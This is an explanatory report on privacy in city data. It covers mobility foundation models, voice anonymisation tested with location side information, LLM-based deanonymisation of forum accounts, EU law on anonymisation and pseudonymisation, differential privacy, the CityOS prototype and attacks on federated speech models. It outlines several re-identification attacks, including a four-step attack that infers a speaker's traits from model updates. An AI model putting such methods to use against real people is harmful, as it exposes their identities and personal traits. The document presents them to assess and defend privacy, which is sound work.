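A mobility foundation model learns from many people's location traces to predict where someone will go next. Because real traces are hard to share safely, developers have looked for ways to share the model instead. *Breaking Data Silos* describes MoveGCL, a model that data holders pass from one to the next. Each holder trains it on traces from its own city without sharing those traces.

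A model trained on one city after another tends to forget the earlier ones. MoveGCL therefore uses an older copy of the model to generate synthetic traces for those cities, and mixes them with real traces from the new city. In Seattle, one of the first cities it learned from, the final model's top guess for the next location was right 32.4% of the time, compared with 32.2% for a model trained on all the real data together and 19.9% for one updated without synthetic traces. The synthetic traces could replace real ones well enough for this purpose, but generating them still takes some real information, because each starts from a location drawn from the old city's actual statistics.

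The developers looked for leaks in three ways:

- **Copying.** For more than 95% of the synthetic traces, no real trace matched at more than half of the time-and-place points. But they scored any pair of different lengths as zero, so a copied stretch inside a longer or shorter trace would not count.
- **Membership.** They tried to tell whether a given trace had been in the training data, and did no better than a coin toss. Their attack used only the similarity between a real trace and the one the model generated from it. They have released the model itself, so an attacker could also study the probabilities it assigns.
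- **Influence.** They estimated how much including certain traces changed the model's output, using epsilon, the measure from differential privacy, where lower is safer. The median was between 0.6 and 0.8 in every city, but the mean was between 2.7 and 3.4.

The gap between median and mean is the most worrying of these results. In all six cities, the mean was higher than the value for three-quarters of the traces tested, so a minority must have had far more influence than the rest. The developers describe the typical level as acceptable, but differential privacy is a guarantee about the worst case, which an estimate from a sample of traces cannot provide. The tests found no widespread copying, which is encouraging, but they don't show how well the model protects people with unusual routines.

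Synthetic traces can't yet fully replace real ones either. *Breaking Data Silos* itself rates them as less varied and less continuous over time. A planner might use them to test software or simulate ordinary commuting, but should be careful when drawing conclusions about night workers or other small groups.

### What remains after deletion

Some models learn from flows of people between areas rather than from records of each person's movements. *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* found that adding these flows improved AI predictions of an area's income, population density and crime. Removing names does not prevent this kind of inference, because the predictions are about neighbourhoods, not individuals.

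Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MoRAX*, built a model that benefits from data on flows between areas but needs none for the city it analyses. They started with AlphaEarth, which summarises each area as a list of numbers based largely on satellite data. A "teacher" model learned to adjust those numbers using flows that the team had compiled from WeChat Pay purchases in shops in five Chinese cities. A "student" model then learned to imitate the adjustments using only the AlphaEarth numbers and the distances between areas.

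Both models were tested on cities that neither had trained on. Only the teacher received the new city's flows. The scores below are the share of the variation between areas that the predictions explained, where 1 is perfect.

| Prediction | AlphaEarth alone | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-particle pollution, Shanghai | 0.506 | 0.915 | 0.917 |
| Crime, Shanghai | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.618 |
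| Check-ins at venues, New York | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.825 |
| Crime, Chicago | 0.050 | 0.367 | 0.662 |

The student kept nearly all of the benefit for pollution, but much less for crime and check-ins, which depend more on what people do.

If the owner of the payment records deleted them now, nobody could steal them, sell them, hand them to the police or search them for one person's shopping, so deletion is well worth doing. But the student model would work exactly as before, even in cities that never supplied any flows, so people could still profit from the movements of the residents whose records were deleted.

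The remaining privacy risk is probably small here because the model learned from totals between areas, which one shopper would barely affect, but Wen and colleagues did not test for leaks. A model like MoveGCL poses a greater risk because it learned from individual traces and can keep generating new ones after the originals are gone.

Deleting location records can make it harder to remove one person's influence from a model trained on them. The most direct way is to retrain the model without that person's trace, which requires keeping everyone else's traces. The leak tests in *Breaking Data Silos* also need real traces to compare with the model. A city that plans to delete its records should therefore run such tests first, and decide at the same time whether to keep the model.

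## What changes when voice, location and personal records are combined?

When someone calls a city about a broken street light, the city usually records their voice and notes the street. The street alone narrows the list of possible callers, but tests of voice anonymisation tend to leave it out. Anonymisation that hides a caller among everyone in the city may therefore fail when the possible callers are limited to one neighbourhood.

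*The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues, 2026) measures how speakers' privacy changes when a recording is combined with side information, meaning facts that accompany the recording or can be linked to it, such as the speaker's neighbourhood. The team knew of no public collection that pairs real voices with detailed locations, and building one would expose the speakers, so they paired real voices with invented locations.

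### Real voices in an invented Rutland

The voices came from 22,024 people who recorded English sentences for Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech collection. The team assigned each speaker to a place in Rutland, a small rural county in England, in proportion to where adults lived in the 2021 census. They also used the census to set the mix of ages and genders in each area, and the number of people living alone, in pairs or in larger households.

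They then disguised every recording with a baseline system from the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge and tested two attackers on the results. The weaker attacker used speaker-recognition software trained on ordinary speech. The stronger one, like the attacker in the challenge, trained its software on speech disguised by the same system. Both could learn the size of a speaker's household and the area where the speaker lived, at one of three sizes, but not anyone's age or gender.

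As in the studies of location traces, the attacker tried to single people out, not to name them. For each target, the attacker scored how closely each candidate's voice matched the target's and accepted those above a threshold. The team set the threshold so that, on average, one candidate would pass. The attack succeeded if exactly one did and failed otherwise.

### How often luck produces one match

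An attacker who knows nothing about a group would still fairly often write a description that fits exactly one member. In a group of 365 people, for example, "born on 4 March" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time.

If a description fits each person with probability *w*, the chance that it fits exactly one of *n* people is

*n* × *w* × (1 − *w*)^(*n*−1).

One person has to fit, the other *n* − 1 must not, and any of the *n* people could be the one. The chance is highest when *w* is 1/*n*, and the formula then becomes

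(1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1).

Thiombiano and colleagues use this as their chance reference, where *n* is the number of candidates who share the location the attacker knows.

| People who share the location | Chance of exactly one match by luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.38 |

If two people share a location, for instance, the voice description may fit neither, both, only the first or only the second. These four outcomes are equally likely, and the attacker succeeds in the two where the description fits only one person. As the group grows, the chance of success falls towards about 0.37. If the location fits only one person, the attacker has already singled them out and doesn't need the voice.

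Earlier work on singling out disguised voices used 0.37 as the reference for every group, which attributes to the voice an effect that comes from the location. When the team drew only 30 candidates, an average of 1.3 of them shared the smallest type of area, and chance alone would have isolated one person 88% of the time.

An engineer can subtract the chance reference to measure how much the voice contributes. The result is less useful for judging a resident's risk, because someone singled out by location alone is just as exposed.

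### A voice among 24 people

The main results are for 12,800 candidates, with one disguised recording of each to search. These are the stronger attacker's scores.

| What the attacker knows besides the voice | Average group size | Chance reference | Probability of isolating one person | Excess over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,800 | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.012 |
| Large area | 2,583 | 0.368 | 0.419 | 0.052 |
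| Medium area | 540 | 0.368 | 0.493 | 0.125 |
| Small area | 123 | 0.370 | 0.585 | 0.215 |
| Small area, lives alone | 24 | 0.378 | 0.718 | 0.340 |

The stronger attacker did barely better than chance from the voice alone. Knowing the small area and that the speaker lived alone raised the probability from 0.380 to 0.718. The chance reference rose by only 0.01, so nearly all of the gain came from matching a voice within a smaller group. This was possible because the disguise had left a faint trace of each speaker. Many of 12,800 people will sound about as close to the disguised recording as the right speaker does, but in a group of 24 there may be no one else who does.

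People in larger households were somewhat safer because more candidates shared their description. The probability was 0.675 for two-person households and 0.632 for households of three or more.

The weaker attacker scored 0.343 from the voice alone, which is below chance. With the small area and a one-person household, it scored 0.395, above the reference of 0.378. This advantage is tiny but larger than the sampling error, and a test without locations would have missed it.

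Location matters less when an attacker has more speech from each person. In a test with 3,200 candidates, the stronger attacker's score from voice alone rose from 0.42 with one recording per person to 0.55 with three and 0.95 with thirty. With thirty recordings, location could add little, although a precise location still helped the weaker attacker. Location adds most to short clips, for which the risk of identification appears lowest when researchers test the voice alone. Street microphones produce such clips, and their owners always know where the clips were recorded.

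An attacker can also benefit from an incomplete list of locations, such as addresses leaked from a delivery company. The attacker can rule out candidates known to live in the wrong area, but has to keep everyone whose location is unknown. Thiombiano and colleagues found that knowing the locations of 10% of speakers raised the overall rate of isolation above the voice-only level, and that most of the increase was among the speakers whose locations were known.

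These figures come from a controlled experiment and do not measure the risk in a real city. The attacker's locations were always correct, whereas real address lists contain errors. On the other hand, the team assigned locations regardless of how people sounded, so the attacker could not use a local accent or familiar background noise as a clue. The team tested only one anonymiser, and a better one might hide more of the speaker's identity. Even in the test with one recording per person, they set the threshold using nine other recordings of each candidate, which an attacker with a single clip would not have.

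The score also counts any case in which exactly one candidate matches, even if that candidate is not the target. A probability of 0.718 therefore does not mean a 72% chance of finding the right person. An attacker who finds the right record would also still not have the person's name.

### Where the name comes from

A recorded speaker's name usually comes from another source. Suppose a city publishes disguised recordings of service calls to help universities build better speech software, and lists the street and month of each call. Two of the recordings come from the same street, and neither includes the caller's name. In one, a woman reports a street light that has been out since builders started work on her loft. In the other, a caller asks about home visits after a stay in a psychiatric ward.

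A neighbour could look up the street in the public register of planning applications, which includes applicants' names. If it lists only one loft conversion that year, the neighbour can identify the first caller. The second call contains no such clue, but perhaps only 20 people on the street called the city that month. With so few voices to compare, software may be able to show that the same woman made both calls.

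None of these sources held both her name and her illness. The neighbour needed the register for the name, the street to shorten the list, and the voice to connect the two calls. If the city had published the district instead of the street, the neighbour would have found dozens of loft conversions and thousands of callers.

The neighbour could easily be wrong at either step. The applicant may be the woman's landlord, or the voice may belong to someone who sounds like her. In that case the neighbour would wrongly believe that someone had been in a psychiatric ward, and that person might not find out why people were treating her differently.

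Closing the register would be a poor solution because residents use it to find out what is about to be built next door. It is also meant to be combined with other sources. Barati (2023), in *Open Government Data Programs and Information Privacy Concerns*, notes that the terms of open government data let people combine it with other datasets, and that supporters often cite the resulting products as an economic benefit. Governments typically release the data without knowing who will use it or controlling how they use it.

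The department that published the calls was in a much better position to prevent the link than the planning office, because it could have checked what was already public. The planning office could not have known that another department would publish calls years later.

### Linking records with language models

That neighbour had to listen to the calls and think to check the register. Language models can now do much of this work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used them to link pseudonymous accounts belonging to the same person. A model extracts clues to someone's identity, such as a job or home town, from what they have written. A search then finds the accounts with the most similar clues, and a model compares the best candidates and rejects weak matches.

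In one test, the team tried to match accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles. In the best result across all their tests, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at that level of accuracy.

People who post for years on a forum reveal far more than someone who calls once about a street light, so the method would probably succeed much less often on service calls. However, it works on ordinary text, which includes a city's call transcripts, while earlier linking methods often needed records with matching columns, such as dates and ratings. Models have also improved and become cheaper to use since that work appeared in early 2026.

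### When the law treats someone as identifiable

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the cost of linking records helps determine whether data is personal, because the law counts only means of identification that are "reasonably likely" to be used. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains how it would apply that test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public could comment on the draft until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

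The regulators first ask whether the information relates to a person. Data about an object can also relate to a person. For example, a taxi firm may collect its cars' locations to plan better routes, but the same data shows when each driver takes a break.

They then ask whether anyone can identify that person. In their view, a person can be identified without a name if they can be distinguished from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. The EDPB gives the example of live CCTV of a street where several people are wearing black suits and several are walking dogs. If only one person is doing both, "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" identifies them.

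Singling someone out can therefore be enough to make data personal in law, but the regulators would not treat every unique record as personal data. They propose checking whether the data contains a unique record, whether someone could link it to other data about the same person, and whether it supports a specific inference about an individual. If none of these is true, the data is anonymous. If any is true, the holder also has to assess whether someone could actually use the data to single a person out.

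A means of identification does not count as reasonably likely to be used if it is impossible to use, would take disproportionate time, cost or labour, or is prohibited by law. These exceptions are narrow in practice. If a company lacks the skill to re-identify anyone but could easily hire someone who has it, the EDPB counts that as a means the company is reasonably likely to use. It treats information that the company has a legal right to obtain in the same way.

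A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it. The regulators accept such a clause only as a supplement to technical protection. However, they generally assume that people will obey the law itself, unless there is evidence that they won't, such as weak enforcement or earlier breaches in similar situations.

The draft also warns data holders against relying on averages. If most people in a dataset cannot be identified but a few can, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data, unless the holder treats the two groups' data separately. A city could not treat its call recordings as anonymous just because most callers live in large households.

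An anonymous dataset can also become personal data again if identification becomes likely enough, so the holder has to consider foreseeable technology as well as what exists today. A city that decided in 2023 that nobody would read through 50,000 transcripts for clues to people's identities should probably reconsider, because a language model can now do this cheaply.

In the planning example, the register is public and the search takes minutes, so the recordings would almost certainly be personal data for anyone who downloaded them. Transcripts without audio or streets are harder to judge, because it depends on what the callers said. (The French regulator's view of street microphones paired with cameras, which raises a similar problem, comes in a later section.)

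### Data that is personal for one holder and not another

The same file can be easy to link for an organisation that has the register or the key to the codes, but almost impossible for one that has neither. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the EU, addressed this difference in EDPS v SRB, a dispute about a failed bank. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), sets out the facts.

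After Banco Popular Español failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors. It invited them to comment and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, agreed. A lower court annulled the supervisor's decision, and the supervisor appealed.

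On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU overturned the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. It held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so the supervisor had not needed to analyse each comment to show that it related to its author. That reasoning seems to cover a resident who calls to complain about a neighbour's party.

The court also held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. If the codes prevent a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient, even though it remains personal for the organisation that holds the key.

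That did not excuse the SRB from telling people about Deloitte. The duty to inform arises when an organisation collects the data, and the SRB knew who everyone was at that point, so whether Deloitte could later identify them made no difference. The case was about the separate data protection law for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the court's reasoning to the GDPR.

Suppose a European city gives coded call transcripts to a university, which chooses its own research questions and has no realistic way to identify the callers. The transcripts could then be anonymous for the university, but they would still be personal data for the city. The city would have to tell callers in advance that the university would receive their transcripts.

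The same transcripts would, however, be personal data for a contractor that analyses them on the city's instructions, even if the contractor's own staff could not identify anyone. The EDPB judges a processor (here, the contractor) by whether its controller (the city) can identify people. Otherwise a city could avoid the law by outsourcing the work.

The university's position also depends on who might receive the data next. In the regulators' reading, if the university is reasonably likely to pass the transcripts to someone who may be able to identify the callers, the transcripts are personal data for that recipient and indirectly for the university. Open publication is even harder to justify, because the publisher has to consider everyone who might read the data. In an earlier case about a press release, the court considered what investigative journalists could find out.

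The judgment makes some useful sharing easier, because a research group that cannot identify anyone may be exempt from duties it could hardly carry out, such as finding one person's record on request. But it also makes the law harder for residents to understand, since whether they have rights over a file can depend on what other information its holder has or could get.

### Proposals to change the EU definition

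In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Information would count as personal only for organisations with realistic means of identifying someone. The National Law Review quotes the proposed text, under which information would not be personal for everyone "merely because another entity can identify that natural person".

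Much of that resembles the court's judgment. The larger change in the Commission's text was that data would not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient might be able to identify people. For example, a data broker might hold no names but sell coded mobility traces to a customer who has a list of home addresses. On the regulators' reading of current law, the traces are personal data for the broker too. Under the Commission's text, the broker could argue that only the customer was handling personal data, and it would then have less reason to ask what its customers planned to combine the traces with.

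The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed both ideas in a joint opinion. They wanted a definition to "say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also argued that the Commission should not decide the scope of data protection law through an implementing act, which it adopts after the main law has passed.

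National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, largely sided with the regulators and had dropped the new definition by April 2026. A note on their draft, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), proposed a separate article on pseudonymisation instead. Under that article, the EDPB would be asked for an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people, as a follow-up to the SRB case.

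A version dated 3 September went further. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reported that this version described pseudonymised data as not personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual, and left the general definition of personal data unchanged. This wording could give researchers more certainty, but its effect on data brokers would depend on whether a broker counts as "unable" to identify someone when its customers can.

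The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition and added wording on pseudonymisation. Rudl (2026) says in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the definition is unchanged only on the surface, because the new pseudonymisation rules are meant to make AI training easier.

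The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can start only after that. *Ranking* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament have proposed to the privacy parts of the package. Until the institutions agree, the existing definition stays in force, and a city that wants to share coded records has to work out what each recipient could link them to.

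## Can a city analyse itself without tracking its residents?

A city can avoid much of the work of checking each recipient by releasing only statistics that no single resident can change much. Exact totals are not safe enough, because Xu and colleagues could sometimes rebuild people's movements from them. Differential privacy limits what the totals reveal. Somebody still holds the records behind the totals, but processing data where it is collected, or on residents' phones, limits how many records anyone holds.

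### Hiding one person in a count

Suppose 120 cyclists cross a junction between 7 and 8 am, and a man who knows about 119 of them wants to find out whether his neighbour was the other one. If the city publishes the exact count, he finds out. If the city adds a random number to the count before publishing it, he can't be sure, because the published figure could have come from 119 cyclists or 120.

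Differential privacy sets how similar those two cases have to be. The definition comes from Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an updated version of a 2006 paper. Take any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results *S*. A publishing method *M* is ε-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*].

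In other words, adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most *e*^ε times as likely. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy.

The noise also depends on sensitivity, the most that one person can change the result. If the city counts each cyclist once, the sensitivity is 1. Dwork and colleagues proved that it is enough to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides, with a scale of

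sensitivity ÷ ε.

With a sensitivity of 1 and an ε of 1, each further step from the true count makes a published figure *e* times (about 2.7) less likely. A published count of 123 is three steps from 120, the true count if the neighbour was there, and four steps from 119, the true count if not. It is therefore about 2.7 times as likely if the neighbour was there, which is the largest ratio an ε of 1 allows.

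If the man started out thinking it was 50–50, the definition also limits how certain he can become.

| ε | Highest certainty he can reach | 95% of published counts are off by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 30 |
| 1 | 73% | 3 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.6 |

The noise depends on how much one person can change the count, not on the size of the crowd, so busy places lose much less accuracy than quiet ones. An error of 30 is 25% of a count of 120 but only 0.25% of a count of 12,000.

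NIST (2023), the US standards agency, suggested in draft guidelines that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values up to 20, and the higher values do not always protect people meaningfully. The final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), is meant to help buyers judge software vendors' promises.

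### What the guarantee covers

Privacy budgets add up, so ten statistics about the same people, each with an ε of 0.1, can reach a total ε of 1 for each person. A budget therefore means little unless the publisher also gives the period it covers. Google's Environmental Insights Explorer, which publishes statistics on how people travel, uses an ε of 2 for each user and week, according to the privacy blog *Ted is writing things*. Over a year, the total for someone who appears every week could reach 104, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful protection, although an attacker might learn far less in practice than that limit allows.

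The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, which is a large advantage over removing names. Even a neighbour with the planning register, a list of addresses and last year's statistics cannot get past the limit.

Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing conclusions about individuals from general facts. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is known to smoke. A study that links smoking to lung disease will lead others to think she is at risk, whether or not she took part. In the same way, an insurer could use noisy statistics to charge everyone in a polluted district more.

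Differential privacy also protects people only from those who see the results, because whoever adds the noise has the exact data. Residents could avoid relying on a trusted body by adding the noise themselves, a method called randomised response. Each phone would report whether its owner cycled past, but give the wrong answer 27% of the time, and the city would correct for the expected number of wrong answers. This gives an ε of 1. But with 10,000 phones, the typical error in the total is about 96 cyclists, compared with 1.4 if a trusted body counts exactly and adds noise once. A city that wants accurate figures for a single junction therefore has good reason to look for something it can trust with the raw data for a short time.

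### Live warnings at one junction

Cavicchioli and colleagues, computer scientists at Columbia and Rutgers, built a prototype called CityOS that gives this role to a small computer beside the sensors. They argue that online advertising came to depend on tracking partly because browsers offered no other way to measure whether adverts worked. They want cities to have an alternative before sending all video to a central store becomes routine.

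In the CityOS example, a camera at a junction is used to warn pedestrians about approaching cars, count people and vehicles every hour, and measure how many people walk from one district to another. CityOS gives each task a different level of access, whereas the usual design would store the video centrally and run all three tasks on it.

The warning software receives live video but runs in a sealed environment with no network connection or permanent storage. It needs about two seconds of recent video to predict whether a car and a pedestrian are about to collide. Before the software's memory reaches a set age limit, the system starts a second copy and feeds it the same video. Once the new copy has enough history, the system switches to it and destroys the old one. Warnings go only to nearby phones and loudspeakers, for example over a private 5G cell with a range of 100 to 300 metres.

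Someone nearby could still record what the junction broadcasts. Cavicchioli and colleagues simulated a car driving for an hour around Midtown Manhattan, which had about 540 junctions in the simulation, and copying everything each junction still held. The car captured 0.11% of the time that people spent at junctions when the junctions kept data for 30 seconds, and 0.95% when they kept it for five minutes. A device left at Times Square captured about 0.1% in either case. A popular phone app that recorded these broadcasts everywhere could collect far more, and the designers leave that problem mainly to regulation.

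Restarting the software can lose video frames. On a desktop graphics card, almost none were lost once the age limit reached ten seconds, but on the smaller computer that a city might fix to a pole, about 17% were lost however long the limit was. The smaller computer still processed around 25 frames a second, which seems enough to spot a car. However, the losses happen when one copy of the software replaces another, and the team did not test whether they could delay a warning.

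This level has no mathematical guarantee. Its protection comes from keeping little and sending it only a short distance.

### Hourly counts and the tracker

CityOS adds noise to the hourly counts because they leave the junction. The amount of noise depends on how much one person can change a count, which is hard to establish with a camera. A website can use accounts to recognise repeat visits, but when a cyclist rides out of view, there is no way to determine from the camera whether the next cyclist is the same person.

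The operator can cautiously assume that one person could account for the entire count. If it expects up to 100 people, the sensitivity is then 100. Alternatively, trusted software can follow each person for a few minutes under a temporary identifier, then delete all identifiers and start again. A perfect tracker would give each person one identifier, and the sensitivity would be 1.

Real trackers lose people behind lamp posts and count them again. Cavicchioli and colleagues checked theirs against 191 people in four public video clips from fixed cameras. It gave exactly one identifier to 56.5% of them, no more than five to about 95%, and nine in the worst case. They therefore set the sensitivity at nine, which needs about one-eleventh of the noise that a sensitivity of 100 would. With Laplace noise and an ε of 1, 95% of counts would be off by less than 27 instead of 300.

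That saving makes the guarantee depend on the tracker. A limit of nine per person holds only if nobody gets a tenth identifier, whereas a limit of 100 holds however badly the tracker performs. The clips were 17 to 35 seconds long, but CityOS would follow people for minutes, so it would have more chances to lose someone and count them again. The designers acknowledge this and call the guarantee empirical. A city would have to repeat the test at its own junctions, with crowds, rain and darkness.

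The counts must also remain useful, and the results on this are mixed. The team added noise to 30 days of counts from a bicycle counter on New York's Williamsburg Bridge and measured the typical relative error, giving large errors extra weight.

| Period of each count | Error with a limit of nine and an ε of 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 277% |
| 6 hours | 29% |
| 12 hours | 8% |

The hourly dashboard is one of the system's main examples, but on this path its figures would be close to worthless. The path is quiet, with counts in the order of 100 over 12 hours, and the same noise would matter much less at a junction with thousands of pedestrians an hour. However, the test leaves out the tracker's own mistakes, because it began with an existing counter's figures. A camera that gives one cyclist two identifiers would count that cyclist twice.

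Longer periods raise another problem. Adding up many noisy hourly counts also adds up their noise. One solution is to publish separate noisy totals for pairs of hours, groups of four, groups of eight and so on. Someone who wants the first six hours can then combine a four-hour total with a two-hour total, and gets two portions of noise instead of six. The price is that every cyclist now affects several published figures. In a block of *N* hours, each hour can affect up to log₂*N* + 2 of them, including one that joins neighbouring blocks. For eight hours, that makes five, so each figure can use only a fifth of the budget. (The prototype uses a more accurate method, but the trade-off is the same.)

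The guarantee covers one person during one tracking period. If the tracker restarts every five minutes, a stallholder who stays for an hour counts as 12 people, and their possible privacy loss is 12 times that of someone who walks straight past. Each junction broadcasts the loss so that an app can keep a running total, but the app can only inform its owner, and the junction keeps counting people however much of their privacy budget they have used.

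### Flows between districts

One camera cannot show where people go next, and a network of cameras could do so only by recognising the same people in different places, which CityOS is meant to prevent. CityOS instead relies on residents' phones to show where people go.

When someone enters a district, the junction broadcasts a request and their phone notes the time and place. When they leave, the phone prepares an encrypted report. A separate service adds up many people's reports without revealing any single one, adds noise to the totals, and gives the city only the noisy totals. Each report uses part of the phone's weekly budget. Once the budget runs out, the phone sends encrypted blanks, so the city cannot tell that the phone has stopped taking part.

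Cavicchioli and colleagues simulated this with 29.2 million metro trips by almost 5 million people in Hangzhou, aiming to estimate how many passengers travelled between each pair of stations. Each trip used 0.5 of the budget.

| Weekly budget (ε) | Trips a phone can report | Error in weekly totals | Error in daily totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 81% | 88% |
| 5 | 10 | 8.3% | 13% |
| 10 | 20 | 2.0% | 2.8% |

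With the privacy budget that NIST considers conservative, the results are useless because most regular passengers use up their budget by Tuesday. A budget of 5 works well because it covers ten trips a week, and 93% of passengers made no more than that. The guarantee is weak for a whole week's travel but stronger for each trip. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a colleague had made a particular journey could become at most 62% certain from the report of that journey. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a planner who wants to know which routes need more trains. Hourly totals had an error of 32% even with an unlimited budget, because a typical pair of stations had only about nine trips an hour.

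The simulation at first assumed that every phone correctly detected when its owner left the metro. In practice, a phone must detect this by comparing its own movements with the anonymous outlines that a camera broadcasts. Software distinguished walking, cycling and driving almost perfectly. Matching a phone to the right outline was harder and scored 0.72 out of 1, even before the team added extra people to make the task more difficult. Passengers who only change trains can be mistaken for people leaving the metro. If the phones' detection scored 0.9, the error in weekly totals could reach 49%.

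The designers seem optimistic in expecting errors near the minimum. They reason that recognising the type of movement works very well, but someone changing trains and someone leaving the station are both walking. The mathematical guarantee for this level is also unfinished. It relies on a resemblance to a proposed web standard for measuring adverts, and the designers have not yet proved the two equivalent.

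### Who still has to be trusted

A camera counts people without phones along with everyone else, and the noise protects them equally, but they have no way to learn how much privacy they have lost. They are also missing from the flows. The Hangzhou data included every transit card user, whereas a city would receive reports only from people who had installed the app. If it planned bus routes from those reports, it could easily overlook children and older people. Counts from station gates could help it correct the totals, but would not show where the missing people went.

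CityOS requires everyone to trust the computer at the junction. Live applications can keep data for at most a few minutes, but CityOS's own trusted services may hold it for days while they prepare statistics. An intruder who gets in briefly would find a few days of data from one place, rather than years of data from the whole city. CityOS does not defend against an intruder who stays. If a single organisation runs all the junctions, nothing technical stops it from pooling their data, and the design assumes that a policy forbids this.

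CityOS is not designed to protect against broad government surveillance, including by an authority that can tap many junctions or compel access to them. This is the most important limit for a city, because the public body that runs the system may be the one that residents worry about. An authority still couldn't obtain last year's movements from CityOS, because nobody would have kept them, but the system would do much less against an order to start recording.

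None of this is a reason to prefer a central video store, which requires all the same trust and keeps much more data. Privacy protection has to be part of the system because it isn't possible to get consent from everyone who walks past a camera.

### When the sensor is a microphone

CityOS could take sound as well as video, but its tests did not include sound. A camera's trusted software can reduce a person to a labelled box. The closest equivalent for a microphone is to send a few numbers describing each second of sound. Chhaglani and colleagues built their library of simple sound measurements on that principle, and added a procedure for avoiding the most revealing measurements in sensitive settings.

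*From Sound to Occupancy* (Chae and Son, 2026) describes a device that detects sounds of office use, such as typing or coughing, so that the lights stay on when someone is sitting still. The device reduces each second of sound to 32 numbers and sends only these to a server. To test how much the numbers reveal, Chae and Son tried to recover the spoken words from them and to identify the speaker among 40 people. Random guessing would identify the right speaker 2.5% of the time.

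| What the device sends | Words recovered | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed sound spectrum, 100 times a second | 94.3% | 98.2% |
| 32 numbers a second | 0.9% | 76.8% |
| 32 numbers, adjusted for background noise | 0.7% | 68.6% |
| 8 numbers, adjusted for background noise | 0.1% | 46.6% |
| Only the probabilities of 16 types of sound | 0.3% | 47.1% |
| The same, after training to hide the speaker | 0.1% | 37.5% |

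Averaging removes the words because speech changes many times a second, but it preserves pitch and timbre, which stay much the same throughout a sentence. Even a list of probabilities for "cough", "keyboard" and "speech" contains enough information about a voice to identify the speaker far more often than chance. Hiding one trait can also make another easier to detect. When Chae and Son trained the 8-number version to conceal the speaker's identity, identification fell to 33.6%, but an attacker's success in telling men from women rose from 66.7% to 85.5%.

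The attacker's task was easy because the audiobook recordings were clean and made close to the microphone, and the attacker had labelled samples of all 40 speakers. Traffic and distance would make the task harder on a street, but nobody has measured by how much. Until somebody does, Chae and Son advise assuming that the numbers can be used to identify people.

A city could keep the numbers on the device and publish only a noisy hourly figure, as CityOS does for video, but the sensitivity problem would be worse for sound. If the figure is the number of minutes with speech, one talkative person could account for all 60. To show that several people were speaking, the device would have to tell their voices apart, which would require something very like a voiceprint. Without one, the city must assume the worst case and either add noise on the scale of the whole hour or publish figures only for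 much longer periods. Measured accuracy is also less dependable for sound, since Kim and colleagues say it is underexplored how well models that detect pedestrians work when moved from one urban setting to another.

### Sharing a model instead of recordings

Some tasks need more than counts. For example, a city that wants software to understand its residents' accents has to train it on their speech. Federated learning lets that speech stay on their phones. A server sends each phone a copy of the model, and the phone trains it on its owner's recordings. The phone sends back only the changes to the model's weights (its internal numbers), which the server combines with the changes from other phones.

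The changes can still reveal something about the speaker. In Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, the attacker runs the server and follows all the rules, but examines each phone's update. The attack has four steps:

1. Take public recordings of people whose age, accent or other trait is known.
2. Train a separate copy of the model on each recording, as a phone would.
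3. Summarise the weights of each copy by their averages, spread and extremes, and work out a typical summary for each group, such as native and non-native speakers.
4. Summarise the target's model in the same way and see which group it is closest to.

The attacker never hears the target. The scores below are the share of correct answers for three widely used speech models. Guessing would get about half right.

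| Trait | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 or 35–44 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Native or non-native accent | 100% | 80% | 93% |
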